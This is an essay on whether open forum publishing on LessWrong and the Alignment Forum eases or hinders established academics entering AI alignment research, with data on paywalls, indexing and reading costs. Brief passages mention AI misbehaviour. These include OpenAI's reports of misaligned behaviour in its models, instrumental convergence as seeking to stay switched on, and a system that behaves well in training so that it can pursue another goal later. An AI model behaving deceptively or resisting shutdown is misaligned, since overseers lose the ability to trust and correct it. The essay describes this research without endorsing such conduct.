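# Does open, informal publishing make AI alignment easier or harder for established academics to enter?

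## How alignment research is published on forums, and what entry costs an academic

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. It includes mathematical and philosophical questions, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, as well as experiments. In "model organisms" work, researchers try to make a real model misbehave in a small, controlled setting to see how easily misbehaviour arises and which remedies work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares this work to biologists' use of the fruit fly. AI companies also publish on the subject. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports on misaligned behaviour in its own models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*.

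Much of the early writing on alignment appeared outside journals and conferences, as free posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers still publish. Some academics find this literature hard to judge, cite and contribute to. Its defenders reply that it is quicker, easier to read and more open to outsiders than journals and conferences. The disagreement matters directly to established academics, meaning researchers who have a doctorate and a publication record in some field but are new to alignment. Their entry cost is the time, money, delay and career risk that come before a first useful contribution.

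### The two forums

LessWrong is a public discussion forum founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning. At first it consisted mostly of his own essays. Users publish posts, which are articles of any length that appear without peer review. Readers comment under a post, and the author can reply there. Readers also vote, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Users accumulate karma from their posts and comments, and their votes carry more weight as their total rises. According to *Vote strength*, a page of the site's documentation, an ordinary vote counts for one point from a new account and two from a user with 1,000 karma. The front page ranks recent posts by a mix of karma and age, so early votes affect how many people see a post.

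Writers publish longer arguments as a sequence, a series of posts meant to be read in order. A sequence partly serves as a textbook, but any user can put one together and no editor commissions it.

The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, had built that site for technical discussion within one school of thought, the mathematical study of idealised agents. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* lists the old site's problems: it was awkward to maintain, new researchers had trouble getting started there, and people working on other approaches had no reason to visit. The LessWrong team opened a beta version of the replacement on 10 July 2018 and fully launched it on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Habryka (2018),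 named an easier start for newcomers as one of the core goals. He offered them a close link with LessWrong and three new introductory sequences, which the team would release at about a post a day.

The Alignment Forum automatically copies every post and comment to LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only a small group of members can post there freely. Members can also promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. LessWrong then shows two karma scores beside each one, one from voters on both sites and one from the alignment specialists. The designers wanted specialists to talk among themselves while newcomers watched, asked questions and occasionally got noticed.

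In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum's page of questions and answers as revised in August 2021, the team explained why they had built a website when other young fields start a journal. Journals or conferences might once have been the best choice, they wrote, but a well-designed forum now offered immediate publication, easy linking and a "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review. They also called the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the basic concepts and methods, and thought such a field would gain most from fast exchange. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments to the forum.

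The rule of thumb on the same page is that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab belongs on the forum. In older disciplines, most of that talk is never published. On the Alignment Forum it appears next to finished research, in the same typeface and with the same kind of score, so a newcomer has to work out which posts are finished research.

### The conventional route

Academics are used to a different system. The author writes a manuscript in the form the discipline expects and sends it to one journal. An editor may reject it at once. Otherwise, the editor asks a few referees, usually unpaid and anonymous, to assess it in a process called peer review. After reading their reports, the editor rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. If asked for changes, the author revises the paper and answers the reports point by point, sometimes through several rounds.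 The accepted version gets a permanent record that other researchers cite, and hiring and promotion committees later count the publication and look at where it appeared.

Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences. According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, an April 2026 plan for a new journal, conferences take submissions in batches with a fixed deadline, which lets organisers recruit reviewers from among the people who have just submitted and pushes everybody to work quickly. A paper submitted in May to NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, usually gets an answer by September. The planners still think this is too slow, and they describe the reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated.

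Philosophers and economists depend on journals, which accept manuscripts all year and have no common decision date. A paper can wait months for its first referee reports, go through a long revision, and still be rejected. Authors may not submit to two journals at once, so the process then starts again at the next one. A year or more between first submission and acceptance is not unusual.

Speed of publication is therefore a poor way to distinguish forums from journals, since many researchers also release preprints, which are versions made public before or without peer review. Machine learning researchers usually post theirs on arXiv, a free server whose moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Economists circulate working papers in much the same way. In fields where this is common, readers have the text within days, though peer review takes much longer. A machine learning researcher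 who turns to alignment is already used to reading unrefereed work, and so has less to adjust to than a philosopher who is used to waiting for the journal version.

### The case for the forums and the case against them

Defenders of forum publishing argue first that it serves readers well. A post is free, appears the day its author finishes it, and can use plain first-person prose because no referee expects a literature review. A reader who is stuck can ask the author in the comments and may get a reply the same evening. Nobody needs a degree or a university affiliation to join in on LessWrong, and Habryka described a system in which specialists could spot and reward good ideas from unknown people. Defenders can also argue that conventional venues suited some of this work badly. *An alignment journal features and policies*, which sets out plans for the new journal, concedes that traditional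 journals often do not know the alignment literature or the problems behind it, and that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. An author with a careful theoretical argument about future systems might have found no referee able to assess it. For work of that kind, the choice was often between posting on a forum and not publishing at all.

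Critics argue that without referees and editors, a newcomer meets thousands of texts with no sign of which ones an expert has checked. Many posts also rely on earlier posts. Academics who build on a post have to defend citing an unrefereed web page, and those who write one have little to show an employer. *An alignment journal features and policies* calls the feedback on informal work "extremely uneven and illegible", and adds that deep expert review is often missing for all but the most popular pieces. The founders of the Alignment Journal similarly complain in their first announcement that preprint servers and forums avoid the slowness of institutions but generally give up quality certification and institutional legitimacy.

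These critics post their plans on LessWrong, and Paul Christiano, whose sequence on iterated amplification is among the forum's recommended first readings, sits on their journal's advisory board, so their criticism is harder to attribute to academic snobbery. But they have a journal to promote, just as the forum's builders had a forum to promote, and both groups argue from experience. Neither group reports having measured how long an academic from another field takes to become useful through the journal or the forum.

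The journal is too new to settle the question. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers and, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, promises authors a permanent, citable version of record. At that time, its website showed four manuscripts under review, two of which had no reviewers yet.

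### What an academic pays, and when

Entry has five steps. They overlap in practice, since people judge a text while they read it, but the forums affect each step differently.

| Step | What the researcher has to do | How often | In the role of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Find the relevant texts and get a copy | For every text | Reader |
| Reading | Learn the vocabulary and background, then follow the argument | Mostly once | Reader |
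| Judging | Decide whether the claims deserve belief | For every text | Reader |
| Citing and publishing | Refer to posts in papers, and put new work into a form that an employer recognises | For every paper | Author |
| Taking part | Learn the customs, earn some standing, answer replies | Once for the customs, then for every exchange | Author |

How often an academic has to do a task matters as much as how long it takes. Suppose an economist needs 60 hours to learn the vocabulary, and then half an hour per post to decide whether to trust it. After 120 posts, the economist has spent as much time judging posts as learning the vocabulary, and each further post adds to the judging. The numbers are invented, but a task repeated for every post will always overtake a one-time task if the economist reads enough posts. A glossary or a good introductory course shortens the one-time task, while a reliable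 mark of quality would save time on every text for the rest of a career.

Poor guidance can add to even the one-time work of getting started. One newcomer who used the forum's question-and-answer page in late 2021 took its reading list literally and began with the first item, an illustrated sequence on embedded agency. In a comment under *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the newcomer recalled finding the sequence a confusing introduction and not realising for a while that there was anything important to read beyond the four texts listed. This is a single case, as the commenter acknowledged.

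Skipping peer review saves an author months, but each serious reader must then do alone some of the checking that two or three referees would have done once for everybody. That is why the founders of the Alignment Journal call peer review a public good and say that researchers supply too little of it. Readers have less extra checking to do when knowledgeable commenters have already criticized a post in detail, or when careless referees would have left them much of the work anyway. Still, academics entering the field start out as readers, and newcomers are the readers least able to do this checking.

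A student entering alignment goes through the same five steps as a professor, but has different constraints on money and time. A professor already reads most journals through the university library, so a free post saves very little money. An enrolled student often has the same access but loses it on graduation, and many of the people who learn about alignment online never had it. For a professor, time matters more than money. *An alignment journal features and policies* gives rough figures for the United States: a typical research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, and a journal with open-access fees typically charges $1,000 to $5,000 to publish it. By those figures, posting on a forum instead saves the author a fee equal to 0.5% to 10% of what the research cost. A format that saved the fee but added a few weeks of sorting through posts would leave a salaried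 researcher worse off, though it might suit a student with free evenings and no grant.

Established academics also have more reputation to lose by posting on forums. A student can post a half-formed idea under a pseudonym and get corrections without losing anything. A professor who does the same under a real name risks being wrong in front of strangers and possibly colleagues, while one who uses a pseudonym gets no professional credit if the idea turns out well. Academic standing doesn't carry over to the forum either, since every new account starts at zero karma.

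Universities regard review on forums as informal, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*, so experts generally get no credit for the time they spend on it. Workshop papers also do not count as formal publications for an academic career. A student may not mind, because a well-received post can serve as a work sample for a research organisation that reads the forums. But an academic on a conventional career path gives up papers that would have counted. This matters less to a tenured professor, who can publish little for a year, than to a postdoctoral researcher with eighteen months left on a contract, who probably cannot.

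## Finding and obtaining the texts: paywalls, search engines and archives

A free post saves readers money only if they would otherwise have had to pay. How often that happens depends on their discipline and library.

### Who meets a paywall

Machine learning researchers rarely meet a paywall. Their large conferences put the proceedings online for free, and OpenReview, a website several conferences use for peer review, shows many manuscripts along with the referees' reports. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that at each of three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, between 79% and 84% of papers from 2022 to 2024 also have an arXiv version. These researchers can therefore usually read papers for free, as they can forum posts.

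Statistics on open access may understate how much computer science research is free to read. *Measuring open access publications* (2023) puts the open share of computer science publications at 11%, below the humanities at 18% and far below fundamental biology at 52%. Its figures come from Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and proceedings that counted arXiv copies only in part. The paper mentions this gap for mathematics and physics, but it probably affects computer science too.

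Philosophers are more likely to encounter paywalls. *Mind* (Oxford University Press), *Noûs* (Wiley) and *Philosophical Studies* (Springer) all sell subscriptions, although some respected philosophy journals are free and many philosophers post drafts. Economics journals often charge too, but a reader can usually find the working paper. Most American law reviews put their articles online for free, but commercial publishers charge for many specialist and European law journals. A reader without a subscription can buy a single article, usually for some tens of dollars, so a reading list of twenty could cost several hundred.

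University libraries spare most academics this expense, but their subscriptions have gaps. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 376 researchers, from doctoral students to full professors, in 76 countries. They compared the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with the Global South.

| What respondents reported | Global North | Global South |
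|---|---|---|
| Institutional access to Elsevier | 83% | 62% |
| Institutional access to Springer/Nature | 81% | 54% |
| Institutional access to Wiley | 67% | 42% |
| Institutional access to Oxford University Press | 43% | 20% |
| Met a paywall they could not pass six or more times in a year | 27% | 48% |
| Never met one | 13% | 6% |

The Oxford respondents came from every discipline, and a chemist may not know whether the library subscribes to *Mind*, so the figure may be less bad for philosophers than it looks. When researchers in the Global North could not get a paper, 52% looked for a preprint, and 46% gave up and used a different paper. About a third of respondents in each group had submitted a manuscript without citing work they knew to be relevant. Paywalls therefore cause some harm even at well-funded universities.

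More persistent researchers can obtain more of the texts. Klebel, Traag and colleagues (2025) needed the full text of 541 studies for a literature review in *The academic impact of Open Science*. They obtained all 541 through library logins, interlibrary loans and emails to authors. Their subject probably helped, since people who study open science tend to publish openly.

### The trial of open access

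The effect of free access is hard to measure because authors may choose to make their best work free. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial. The American Physiological Society let them control access to new articles in 11 of its journals. Between January and April 2007, they picked 247 articles at random and made them free on publication. Only subscribers could read the other 1,372 for the first year, as is normal for those journals.

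In the first six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads as web pages, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more unique visitors, excluding known software robots. Citations did not rise. After nine to twelve months, 59% of the free articles had been cited, against 63% of the others. With other differences between articles held constant, the estimated effect of free access was 5% fewer citations (95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 10% more).

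Davis (2011), in *Open access, readership, citations*, extended the trial to 36 journals across the sciences, social sciences and humanities. Over three years, 712 free articles again drew more downloads than 2,533 subscription articles, but no more citations. His explanation is that the people who write papers are concentrated at research universities that already subscribe. The extra readers mostly use research and rarely publish any. EASE (2008) reported that Fiona Godlee, then editor of the BMJ, interpreted the first results the same way.

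Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who campaigns for open access, disputed the first trial on the day it appeared. Harnad (2008), in *Davis et al's 1-year Study of Self-Selection Bias*, objected that it covered only one year and had no control group of articles that authors had made free themselves. Without that group, the trial could not show that authors' choices explained the citation advantage others had found. It found only 20 such articles, too few to test this. The longer trial only partly addressed the first objection, because the physiology journals' subscription articles also became free after twelve months.

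Later studies looked for articles that had become free without the author choosing it. *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research* (Gargouri, Hajjem, Harnad and colleagues, 2010) compared voluntary with compulsory posting in 27,197 articles and found a citation advantage in both cases. *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage* (Ottaviani, 2016) used articles that opened automatically when an embargo ended, and estimated an advantage of up to 19%, with better articles gaining more. *The state of OA* also mentions a statistical model designed to remove the effect of authors' choices, which still left an advantage of 8%. An effect of that size is within the first trial's confidence interval, so the trial is good evidence against the very large effects reported in earlier work, but weak evidence against a small one.

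Studies in the wider literature disagree on whether open access papers are cited more. Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021), in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, reviewed 134 studies, of which 64 found an advantage, 37 found none and 32 found one in only part of their sample. Only two were randomised. The reviewers rated three studies as having a low overall risk of bias, and those three disagreed with one another. Newer observational studies also disagree. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) associates open access with 26% more citations after controls, whereas *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025), which uses French data, finds a positive association only in medicine and biology and a negative one in other fields.

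An academic entering alignment comes from another field, so citations across disciplines are more relevant. In *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?*, Nishikawa and Murakami (2024) tracked citations through 2022 for papers published in 2017. In 13 of 18 natural science fields, papers in fully open journals received more citations from outside the field than subscription papers did. Computer science was one of the 13, but two journals accounted for 92% of the outside citations to its top-ranked open journals. One publishes statistical software and the other bioinformatics, and both contain a few papers with exceptionally high citation counts. Citing these papers is very different from an economist taking up an argument about advanced AI.

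Nobody has run a comparable trial with forum posts, so any lesson for alignment is drawn by analogy. If Davis is right about who the extra readers are, free posts most help people without access to a well-stocked university library, and professors who have that access gain little beyond convenience.

### Why an ordinary search misses forum posts

Academics commonly start a literature search with Google Scholar, a free search engine for scholarly writing, or a subscription database such as Scopus. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* requires a website to consist mainly of scholarly articles, which can include preprints and technical reports but not magazine articles or editorials. Each article needs its own web address, and readers must be able to see the abstract or full text without logging in. Google's software must also be able to identify the title, at least one author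 and the publication date. A site can supply these in meta tags, which are hidden labels in a page's code. If any of the three is missing from the tags, the software ignores them all and guesses from the layout, taking the largest text at the top of the page as the title and looking for authors' names beside it.

Forum posts meet several of these conditions. They are free, and each has its own address and shows a title, a date and a name, though the name may be a pseudonym. It is less clear whether a forum as a whole qualifies. The Alignment Forum comes close, but LessWrong also publishes personal essays and posts on many unrelated subjects.

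The guidelines also warn that menus built with JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, can stop the software from finding articles. *Academic Papers*, a topic page on LessWrong, carries a notice that the site needs JavaScript to work properly. In a comment under *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the essayist Gwern doubted that this was the obstacle, guessed that Google Scholar builds on Google's ordinary web index, and listed the meta tags that had eventually got gwern.net included.

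Experience on a related site suggests that indexing is patchy without meta tags. Slattery (2022) was looking for behavioural science papers when he noticed that Google Scholar had begun to return posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on software developed for LessWrong. Some had the wrong titles. A commenter under *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* searched for entries from the forum alone and found only about 48. This count is rough, because Google advises against measuring coverage this way. The commenter attributed the wrong titles to missing meta tags, and a developer offered to add them.

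The idea came up again later on LessWrong, when Yalvacer wondered in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* whether tags would suit every front-page post or only those that the site's editors had selected. One commenter favoured tagging everything, arguing that roughly 100,000 more pages would hardly burden an index of hundreds of millions. According to LTU's *Academic Profiles*, a university library guide, Google Scholar has no form for authors to submit their work, and uploading it to a repository or preprint server works better. That is one argument for the proposal to put forum posts on arXiv.

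Even if forum posts had tags for title, author and date, Google Scholar could still miss their citations. It finds citations by reading a reference list, which must have a standard heading and formal entries, but forum authors mostly link to papers mid-sentence. A post that criticises a paper may therefore be in Google Scholar but missing from the paper's "Cited by" list, which academics rely on to find responses to a result.

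### How a literature review goes wrong

*A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* describes a collection of alignment writing up to 2022. The two largest sources that did not duplicate others were the Alignment Forum, with 2,138 texts, and arXiv, with 707 papers. Somebody who searched only arXiv would have found about a quarter of these texts, but a larger share by length, because posts are shorter than papers on average.

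Even a careful formal literature review can miss forum posts. Klebel and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, then followed citations to and from the studies they found. They also looked for reports published outside journals, but accepted these only from a "recognized stakeholder". More than a third of their final 485 studies came from the steps after the database search. In alignment, the same rules would probably exclude even an influential post if its author were pseudonymous.

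Suppose an economist who studies voting rules wants to know how they bear on alignment. Google Scholar returns papers on computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences, and their reference lists lead to more papers. The economist may never find *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post in which the researcher Andrew Critch rates computational social choice and other fields by how much they could help prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. The post has 37 comments and is the first entry on LessWrong's page for academic papers. The economist might then submit a manuscript that presents the connection as new, and a referee from an economics journal probably wouldn't notice that Critch had already discussed it unless they read the forum.

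An economist who knows about the forums can find the post quickly. LessWrong has a search engine, and its users tag posts by topic, so a tag page works as a rough bibliography. A post usually links to the earlier posts it builds on, and LessWrong lists later posts that mention it, much as Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given paper. Learning to use these tools takes perhaps an afternoon.

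Searching only the forums can miss relevant academic papers. LessWrong's academic papers page collects posts that link to or summarise formal papers, so a paper appears there only if a user has written about it. Decades of work on voting could be missing because nobody has posted about it.

AI search tools could help with the first mistake because they can open free posts, but journals are harder for them. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) classifies 86.5 million of 124 million articles as subscription-only, and argues that machines can legitimately learn what these articles contain only from the open literature. A tool limited to that literature could find Critch's post but miss a paywalled article on the same question that the economist could have opened through the university library.

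## Reading the texts: style, vocabulary and assumed background

Once the economist has opened Critch's post, they need time to understand it. Prose style, the number of unfamiliar terms and the amount of earlier writing that the author takes for granted all affect how long this takes. An informal post can have easy sentences and still be hard to understand for someone who lacks the background.

### An early test with machine learning researchers

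*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates 2022) reports a small pilot study in which Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, to randomly chosen authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. About 28 researchers went through all eight introductions and rated on seven-point scales how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

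Three of the introductions came from professors who work on AI: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook. John Schulman and Paul Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for a foundation that funds AI safety research. The eighth was a talk by Gates about interviews with roughly a hundred AI researchers. The table lists the introductions from most to least preferred on the three scales combined, although Gates and Burns counted second and third place as a tie, and fourth and fifth as another.

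| Introduction | Form | Place in the reading order | Time allotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | Blog posts | Second | 30 minutes |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Talk | Sixth | 45 minutes |
| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Essay | First, with Russell | 30 minutes for both |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Forum post | Seventh | 15 minutes |
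| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Short essay | First, with Bowman | 30 minutes for both |
| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Talk | Fifth | 30 minutes |
| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Blog post | Fourth | 30 minutes |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Talk | Third | 30 minutes |

Steinhardt ranked first on every scale. Carlsmith ranked last for liking and informativeness, and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. In written answers, several participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or human extinction. Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by their peers. Gates and Burns themselves thought highly of the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces,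 which were popular among people already concerned about AI risk.

The order at the top is less certain than the order at the bottom. On the liking scale, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that if readers liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would turn up about 29% of the time. The commenter treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces. A paired test, which uses the difference between each person's two ratings, would have suited the data better.

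Even a clear ranking would be weak evidence about style, because the introductions differed in many other ways. Participants could see who had written each one, and many wanted to hear from AI researchers. Reputation cannot explain the whole order, though, since Russell finished in the middle and Gates, who is not an AI researcher, finished near the top. The content also differed. Steinhardt mostly argues that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, which a reader can accept without believing that they threaten humanity, while Carlsmith argues that they do threaten it. One commenter pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were less insistent about the threat.

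Everyone also went through the material in the same order. Carlsmith came right after Steinhardt, and Schulman came after more than three hours of other material. Gates and Burns could not tell how much fatigue or contrast affected the scores.

The study included no journal or conference papers, and only Schulman wrote his piece as a forum post. This is the larger problem for comparing forums with journals, because the ranking cannot show whether these researchers would have found papers easier to read. Informality does not seem to have been much of an obstacle for them, though, since their favourite was a set of blog posts.

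The researchers in the study might also rate the argument differently today, even if the prose had not changed. In 2022, readers who wanted empirical evidence of misaligned AI could find little. OpenAI now reports misbehaviour in its own models, so an introduction to the subject can begin with actual cases.

### How many researchers know the vocabulary

More recently, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated how well they knew various terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who said they had never heard of a term or had only heard of it, the two lowest answers.

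| Term | Rough meaning | All participants | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
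| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing a model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing which variables depend directly on one another | 41% | 44% |

The first four terms come from alignment and the last two from ordinary machine learning. Most academics in the sample would have had to look up "instrumental convergence" to read a post that used it. But specialist vocabulary is also a barrier within an established discipline, since 44% of the sample would have had trouble with a paper on Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks.

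Forum publishing does not fully explain why alignment terms are unfamiliar. "Scalable oversight" became known through "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 arXiv paper by machine learning researchers, yet nearly two-thirds of the academics knew little or nothing about the concept. Researchers read what their own projects require, so they can miss even a free paper in the right format.

Field's abstract makes the gap look wider than the detailed results do. It gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Some of the others had heard of it or knew a little about it.

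The sample may also have been skewed towards people unusually interested in AI safety, since Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Participants rated their own knowledge rather than taking a test. Field did not target philosophers, lawyers or economists, so the figures cannot show how much more vocabulary they would have to learn.

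A low rating also doesn't measure how long a term takes to learn. Field's appendix defines each alignment term in a sentence or two, and an academic could read all four definitions in a couple of minutes. Learning the arguments for and against instrumental convergence takes longer, and a reader who follows a link to an earlier post can end up reading for an evening.

Field also tested four readings, with a better design than the 2022 pilot. Each participant read one short passage, assigned at random, and stated their beliefs about AI before and after. The passages were Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Participants responded most favorably to Russell's passage, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the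 effects of the four. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms.

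### What academics do with a link to a post

Some academics discount a text because it is a blog post, before its vocabulary becomes a problem. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, described between 100 and 200 conversations, ranging from short chats at poster sessions to invited talks. Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen, and most of the people he spoke to were also doctoral students. He found that they tended not to take blog posts seriously when he sent them, but did take papers seriously, even arXiv papers that had not been peer reviewed.

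This is one person's recollection, and he doesn't say how many people received posts or papers. He spoke to only a handful of professors, the group most relevant here, and warns against reading much into their reactions. His list of useful things to send contains two arXiv papers and one forum sequence, "AGI safety from first principles", so he evidently found some forum writing useful.

Hobbhahn advises people to "speak in the language of academics" and begin with a technical problem, such as how to understand what happens inside a neural network. In his experience, listeners lost interest when he opened with human extinction. The 2022 ratings fit this advice but are not entirely independent support for it. Gates and Burns mostly selected one kind of material, and they mention Hobbhahn's account as one reason to expect machine learning researchers to prefer it.

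Hobbhahn also learned from the conversations that researchers had already written a great deal about interpretability and robustness, and he concluded that people in AI safety sometimes redo existing work. A commenter who was fairly new to LessWrong wrote that forum writers sometimes gave a new meaning to a term academics already used, and that searches for other terms led only to LessWrong or blogs. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell has also complained about the jargon.

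A familiar word with a new meaning can mislead an expert more than a beginner. A machine learning researcher who sees "optimizer" will probably think of the algorithm that adjusts a network during training, but in some alignment writing the word also covers a trained network that searches through possible plans. The researcher has no reason to look up such an ordinary word, and may read several pages before noticing the different meaning.

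### How readable journals are

Forum authors write in a plainer style and can spend three paragraphs on an intuition if they think it needs them. When a philosopher asks in the comments what a reward function is, later readers can also read the author's reply.

Academic prose is a low standard to beat. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, scored 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals, published between 1881 and 2015. One of their two measures was the Flesch formula:

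Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier texts, and the scores fell steadily over the period. The second measure, which also counts uncommon words, showed the same trend. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 papers on cave research and found that those with more jargon in their titles and abstracts tended to receive fewer citations. Specialist language may therefore put off colleagues as well as the public.

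Neither study covers forum posts, and the Flesch formula would not measure much of what makes them difficult. "Agent" counts as an easy word because it has two syllables, but an economist, a philosopher and a machine learning researcher may each understand it differently. A post full of short words and references that only insiders recognize could be rated very easy to read.

Forum regulars have trouble with academic papers, too. David Reber, commenting on a forum discussion, said the learning curve is steep in both directions. In his view, forum readers want summaries of academic papers, academics want forum work to appear in journals, and each side expects the other to adapt. Much of what looks like bad writing may be writing for people who already know the subject. An alignment researcher with ten years on LessWrong would probably read an article in *Noûs* as slowly as a philosopher reads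 a post on training neural networks.

### The same text on a forum and on arXiv

One well-known work appeared in both places with almost the same wording, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the venue from that of the prose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what could happen if training produced a neural network that itself searched for the best way to achieve some goal.

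"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the resulting network a mesa-optimizer. The training algorithm selects networks that do well on the base objective, which the programmers specify. The network selects its actions according to a mesa-objective, which nobody has specified directly. The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what the programmers want.

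For example, the two objectives can differ when programmers train an agent to find the door in a maze and every door in training is red. The agent earns the same reward whether it learns to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may still find its way skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

A lawyer can follow that example without knowing any machine learning. The same lawyer would get little from a footnote a few pages earlier about a system that plans by "tree search in a latent representation of the environment states". The difficulty varies this much within one section, whichever version the lawyer reads. The opening section defines more than a dozen terms, some of which will remind readers of ideas in their own field. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioral objective as the goal that an observer could infer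 from its actions. An economist might see this as related to revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose.

The forum version of *Risks from Learned Optimization* divides the text into five posts, one for each main section. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), describes it on the contents page as a sequence version of the paper. The arXiv version has between 120,000 and 130,000 characters, depending on the file format, including references and glossary. That is about 19,000 words at 6.5 characters per word, counting the space. The Alignment Forum lists 84 comments under the five posts. At 150 words each, roughly the average for the first post, they would add 12,600 words.

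| | arXiv paper | Sequence without comments | Sequence with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length | 19,000 words | 19,000 words | 31,600 words |
| Comments attached | None | Skipped | 84 |
| Works cited in the opening section | 8 | 7 | 7, plus any in the comments |
| Time at 200 words per minute | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Time at 100 words per minute | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 5.3 hours |

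The faster assumed reading speed suits someone who already knows the background, and the slower one suits someone who has to stop and think. At either speed, a newcomer's background makes a bigger difference than the choice of website. Reading the comments adds about two-thirds to the time, but nobody has to read them all.

The reading is manageable partly because the paper cites only eight works in its opening section. Five are machine learning papers. The others are a post by the researcher Daniel Filan about why a bottle cap is not an optimizer, a page on Arbital (a website that explained alignment concepts), and a source for the word *mesa* that the forum version does not cite. Hubinger and colleagues restate the point they need from each, so a newcomer can keep reading without opening any of them. Other authors only link to the earlier argument. If a post required four earlier posts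 of 2,500 words each, a newcomer would have to read 10,000 more words first, which would take 50 minutes at 200 words a minute.

The comments helped the authors as well as the readers. Under the third post, Wei Dai asked why the authors had left out iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal for training safe AI systems. evhub replied that he had then added a footnote to the paper, but had left the forum sequence unchanged to avoid disturbing its bibliography numbers. A reader also objected that *mesa* is not Greek for "below". The sequence now translates it as "within", but the paper still has "below".

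Some posts also have far fewer comments to help readers. The first two have 68 of the 84 comments, while the fourth, about a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later, has six. A reader who gets stuck there has much less discussion to consult, and authors may no longer be checking for questions years after posting.

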